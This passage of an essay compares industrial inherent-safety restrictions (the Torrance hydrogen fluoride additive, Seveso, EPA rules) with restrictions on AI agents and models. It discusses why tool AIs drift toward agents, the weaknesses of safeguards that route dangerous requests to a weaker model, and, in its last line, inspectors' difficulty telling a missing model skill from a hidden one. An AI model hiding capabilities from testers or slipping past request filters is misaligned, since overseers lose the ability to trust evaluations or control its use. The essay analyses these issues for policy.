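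The figures also cannot test one of Kletz's main reasons. In Lawrence's data, maintenance is fixed at 4% of the equipment cost, and insurance and property tax at 1% of the investment, for every route. If a plant saved money because it had fewer alarms to test or a lower insurance premium, the figures would not show the saving unless the plant was also cheaper to build.

Six routes are also too few to settle the question, as Lawrence warned. The case is plausible for a new plant with fewer steps and smaller vessels, but much weaker for an existing plant, whose owner has already paid for the more hazardous equipment.

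### Modified hydrogen fluoride

Hydrogen fluoride is a strong and potentially lethal acid. Some refineries use it as a catalyst to make alkylate, a high-octane ingredient of petrol. In 1986 two companies sponsored test releases in Nevada, and all the acid stayed in the air. Two miles away, the concentration was still twice the lethal level, according to *Status Update on PR 1410* (2019), a presentation by South Coast AQMD, the air-quality regulator for the Los Angeles area.

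The city of Torrance sued to stop Mobil from using hydrofluoric acid at its refinery there. Undark's *Activists and Oil Refiners Square Off Over Hydrofluoric Acid* (2018) describes the settlement, which a court approved around 1990. Mobil could either switch to sulfuric acid by the end of 1997 or develop, by the end of 1994, a form of hydrogen fluoride that would not produce a dense cloud. It chose the second option, an example of moderation, and mixed in sulfolane so that more of any leaking acid would fall to the ground as liquid.

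The first mixture contained about 30% additive, which caused "operational instability" in the unit, according to a 1999 report by the refinery's safety adviser. Mobil reduced the percentage. LAist's *Citizen digging triggers proposed ban on toxic chemical at Torrance refinery* reports that the city council agreed to 10% at a closed meeting in the late 1990s. Neither the city nor the refinery told the regional air regulator, which later found no record of having approved the change. By 2017 the mixture contained about 7% additive at Torrance and 6% at Valero's refinery in nearby Wilmington, according to South Coast AQMD's *PR 1410 Working Group Meeting #3* (2017).

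The regulator can't put all the blame for this on the refineries. It signed an agreement with the Wilmington refinery in 2003, and the company that now owns Torrance says it understands that the agreement accepted 6%.

Torrance Refining Company and its regulator's staff disagree about how much protection is left. The company says that half of any leaking acid would fall to the ground. The staff put the benefit at 35% at most and probably less, and point out that nobody has tested the mixture at the temperature, pressure and concentration now in use. The company's *Goldfish Tests and Water Mitigation* (2019) replies that the staff presented the history of testing narrowly and out of context. The company also says that the modified acid has had no effect outside the refinery since 1997, but that record of good operation does not establish how the acid would behave in a large leak.

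The refinery's own worst-case estimate depends heavily on add-on safeguards. South Coast AQMD's *PR 1410 Working Group Meeting #5* (2017) reports that the estimate covers a 4,700-gallon tank and assumes the additive and a set of metal and plastic barriers would bring 89% of the acid to the ground. About 5,200 pounds would stay in the air, enough to affect an area with 255,524 residents. If the barriers failed and the additive alone brought down half the acid, about 23,500 pounds would stay airborne. If the additive brought down only 35%, the regulator's figure, about 30,500 pounds would stay airborne, nearly six times the refinery's estimate.

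Barriers can fail in the same accident that causes the leak. In February 2015, an explosion at Torrance threw a 40-ton piece of equipment to within five feet of the acid tanks.

In 2018 the refinery was still citing a 1994 Mobil risk assessment that found the modified acid 24 times safer than sulfuric acid, even though Mobil had since reduced the amount of additive. Local activists argue that the models behind the assessment assumed more additive than the refinery uses.

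After the explosion, the regulator's staff proposed that both refineries either phase out the acid within five to seven years or prove that a serious leak would not reach the community. In August 2019 the refineries offered extra safety equipment instead, and the board accepted a week later. South Coast AQMD's *Storage and Use of Hydrogen Fluoride at Petroleum Refineries* now lists the phase-out as a "former" proposal. Residents had first been promised an acid that would not form a cloud, but they got better add-on safeguards instead.

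Mobil had committed to a safer acid before showing that a refinery could run on it. The unit did not run properly with 30% additive, so the design wasn't useful even before anyone weakened it, and greed alone doesn't explain all this.

Replacing hydrogen fluoride is also expensive and introduces another hazard. The Torrance refinery estimates that switching to sulfuric acid would cost $900 million, including a plant to regenerate the acid. Around the time of the settlement, *Oil & Gas Journal*'s *Mobil to Halt or Change HF Use at Refinery* put the cost of an alternative at about $100 million. The two estimates may not cover the same equipment, and prices have risen, but waiting clearly did not make the change cheaper. Sulfuric acid does not form a toxic cloud, but using it would require about 50 more truck trips a day. The steelworkers' union wants refineries to abandon hydrogen fluoride,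 but partly because of the added truck trips, it does not want Torrance to convert to sulfuric acid and would prefer newer catalysts.

Undark reported in 2018 that the few refineries building new alkylation units were choosing sulfuric acid, but no American refinery had converted an existing unit to it.

### Restrictions that depend on their surroundings

A restriction can stop working even if nobody changes it. In 1976 a reactor at Seveso, in Italy, was making trichlorophenol at 158 °C. The mixture could run away at temperatures as low as 185 °C, and the steam that heated the reactor was normally at 190 °C. Demand for steam then fell, and its temperature rose to 300 °C, although the reactor itself had not changed. Lawrence reports that the hotter steam probably overheated the surface of the liquid and started the runaway, which spread dioxin over the surrounding area. Steam below 185 °C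 could not have started the runaway, but that protection would have depended on something keeping the steam that cool.

A safety record can also mislead when a company moves a component into a new system. Kroll and colleagues describe how Boeing, under business pressure, told regulators that a subsystem's good performance in a military tanker was enough evidence for using it in the 737 MAX-8. The subsystem worked differently in the new aircraft in ways Boeing did not explain to pilots, and fatal crashes followed.

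An AI agent's surroundings change far more often than an aircraft's. A company might start with an agent that reads documents, then let it search the web, and later connect it to the staff's email. Each addition is useful, but the person who approves the email connection may not know that the agent can already read the salary files. The bypass pipe at Flixborough was also a modest change that nobody checked properly.

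An inherent safety claim about an agent should lapse whenever someone changes the agent's tools, data or underlying model, until an engineer has checked again what the agent can affect. The Torrance refinery had no such rule for its 1994 assessment. Repeating the check is tedious, but software could flag each change.

### Rules that require companies to consider safer designs

New Jersey and Contra Costa County, in California, require companies to review inherently safer options. New Jersey's environment department reported in 2010 that plants had adopted or scheduled further measures after these reviews. But the state's rule also covers some add-on safeguards, so a count of new measures does not show how much hazard the plants removed.

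A company can complete an inherent safety review and still leave the hazard in place. In August 2012 a corroded pipe burst and started a fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, a city in Contra Costa County with an ordinance modelled on the county's. About 15,000 people sought medical treatment. The US Chemical Safety Board's interim report on the fire (2013) found that Chevron's staff had recommended steel that resisted corrosion better in earlier years, but the refinery's inherent safety reviews had not led it to upgrade the pipe.

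The federal requirement has changed with each administration. A 2017 rule required some companies to study safer alternatives. Mike Wright of the steelworkers' union called it "weak tea" because he thought oil companies probably wouldn't publish studies that found the alternatives better and affordable. The first Trump administration removed much of the rule, and the Biden administration restored and expanded it in 2024. In March 2025, EPA announced that it was reconsidering the 2024 version.

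The EPA published its new proposal on 24 February 2026 and had not finalized it by late April, according to Williams Mullen's *EPA’s Proposal to Change the Clean Air Act Risk Management Program Rule* (2026). Haynes Boone's *EPA Proposes Rollback of Chemical Accident Prevention Rules* says existing plants would no longer have to assess whether safer alternatives are practicable, or adopt safeguards from that analysis. The agency calls its proposal a "common sense approach". The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Trump Administration Weakens Safeguards, Putting Millions of People at Risk* (2026) objects that it endangers workers, emergency crews and people living beside the plants.

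Sidley Austin's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026) notes that many of the 2024 requirements are not yet due, including some that the proposal would change. Companies may never have to meet them. Each version of the rule has also drawn lawsuits, most of which are still pending. A company planning a plant that will run for 40 years can't treat such a requirement as settled, so it has a reason to wait.

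### The argument that tools give way to agents

In AI, the best-known argument that a restriction will not last is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), an essay by the independent writer Gwern Branwen about systems that only answer questions. The argument has four main premises:

1. An agent gets more done than an equally intelligent tool, because it does not have to wait for a person to act.
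2. Learning to act also makes a system better at answering, because it can choose what to read, which calculations to run and when to stop.
3. People and companies that are free to choose will pick the system that does more for them.
4. Those who keep to tools cannot stop others from using agents, and will lose business to them.

If all four hold, a world that uses only tools is unstable, even if most people would prefer it.

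**The first premise** has much better evidence now than it had in 2016. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) gave agents freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measured how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 on the same benchmark, and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A system that only gives advice can't compete for these projects unless a person does the work.

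The index compares agents with professionals, but to fully test the premise it would have to compare agents with professionals who use the same model as a tool. Agents also still fall short on most projects, which gives customers a reason to keep someone checking the work, although that reason weakens as scores rise.

The second premise is partly right. A model that can search, run a calculation and check the result often gives a better answer than one that has to reply at once, but it doesn't need permission to delete files or spend money to do this. The premise explains why developers connect models to sources of information, but it gives them much less reason to let models change things.

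Buyers are more likely to choose the more capable system when its accidents would harm someone else. A company has good reason to restrict an agent that might wipe the company's own sales records. At Torrance, by contrast, the refinery gains from producing petrol while its neighbours bear much of the risk. Kroll and colleagues observe that incentives shift effort from safety to functionality because people see safety work as adding cost and delay. The third premise is therefore strongest where the harm falls on outsiders, as it would if an agent broke into other companies' computers.

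The fourth premise describes an unregulated market fairly well. A law firm that checks every step by hand will struggle to compete with one that does not, at least until the second firm has an expensive accident. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) raises a similar concern and calls for broader agreement on standards to prevent a race to the bottom under competitive pressure.

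Together, the premises make a strong case that general-purpose systems will not stay tools, but they do not establish that every restriction will be removed. If the argument is right, owners will face pressure to give agents more autonomy, but they can do that while letting each agent access only a few systems. For example, a company might need an agent that writes and tests software all night but have no use for one that can access its payroll.

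### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of a leap in its hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so they could secure their software. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was a real jump, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

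On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. According to the announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), the release included safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

Neither arrangement removed the capability. Limiting access to Mythos Preview worked like the empty land around a refinery, because the hazard was just as large but fewer people could reach it. That protection depends on the access controls and the conduct of the chosen organisations, but it does not require anyone to judge each request.

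Fable 5's protection depends on recognising dangerous requests and sending them to a weaker model. For the requests that reach it, the weaker model is a real substitution, because it lacks some of the strong model's skill. But a dangerous request that looks innocent still goes to the strong model, so the protection is an active safeguard under the worst-output test. For the general public, this add-on protection replaced limited access after about two months.

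Anthropic's reasons make this less of a reversal than it sounds. The company restricted Mythos Preview because of what it could do to insecure software, and gave it to people who could fix that software. This gave defenders a head start, which is temporary by nature. Fixing a flaw also removes a hazard from the software itself, because even a very capable model cannot exploit a flaw that no longer exists. But two months is a short time to repair the world's software, and programmers keep introducing new flaws.

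Commercial demand surely mattered too, though the dates alone don't show how much was due to demand and how much to progress on the safeguards. The US government also intervened rather than leave the decision to the company. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July.

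Of the three ways a claim can fail, this case is closest to the one in which the hazard moves elsewhere. Even if Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview restricted forever, a similar capability would still have reached the public in a different product. A promise about one model is weak evidence of what its developer or a competitor will sell next.

### What can keep a restriction in place

The most promising response is to design restrictions that sacrifice few useful abilities and are easy to adopt. Shah and colleagues write that removing a dangerous capability entirely would be ideal, but that doing so had so far proved technically difficult and might damage useful abilities too much to be practical. They also want safety measures that developers can quickly add to their existing methods, partly because they find it plausible that very powerful AI will arrive by 2030. A measure that requires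 a new kind of model may not be ready in time.

Doubts about removing knowledge from models seem too strong for narrow subjects, since filtering training data has removed some specialised biology with little loss of capability. Restricting a model's actions can reduce capability more, as CaMeL's fixed programs do. A company under pressure to offer more capability will probably keep the filter longer than the fixed program. That is a problem because the filter doesn't stop an agent from deleting a database.

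Some customers want a narrow system anyway. A firm that buys software to sort invoices gains nothing if it can also browse the web, and every extra ability needs more testing. Developers of specialised scientific models can also leave out data that few of their users need. But a supplier may find it cheaper to sell everyone the same general model and instruct it to act as an invoice sorter. The model inside the product then still has its other abilities, and only an instruction restricts their use.

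Lawsuits have had mixed results. At Institute, Bayer gave up methyl isocyanate production soon after residents sued. At Torrance, a lawsuit produced the original settlement, but the city later agreed privately to weaken it. Liability can at least outlast a regulation. The law firm Haynes Boone advises companies to consider whether dropping crisis-management safeguards after the federal rollback could expose them to negligence claims in a future accident. The threat of liability is weaker for AI if nobody can trace the harm to a particular model, as may happen when an attacker runs an open-weight model on a private computer.

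Some restrictions have lasted. The newer nitroglycerine process cut the reaction time from two hours to two minutes. An owner who went back to the older process would need a far bigger vessel to make the same amount, so there is a commercial reason to keep the safer design. Owners can also remove a hazard late in a plant's life if a better replacement appears. By 2018 Chevron had committed to converting its hydrogen fluoride unit in Salt Lake City to a new ionic liquid catalyst, which is easier to contain.

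The ban on CFCs is the best example of a restriction that survived even though it was not the cheapest choice for everyone. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, came to bind almost every country to phase them out, so a manufacturer that gave them up did not lose its customers to one that had not. But emissions of one of them, CFC-11, rose again in the 2010s, and fell only after scientists had noticed the rise and traced much of it to eastern China.

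The scientists found the cheating by measuring the air, which no factory could prevent. No comparable outside measurement can show whether a developer has put a dangerous skill back into a model that it runs on its own servers, so an agreement to leave such skills out would need inspectors with access to the models. Like any other tester, those inspectors would have difficulty telling a missing skill from a hidden one.
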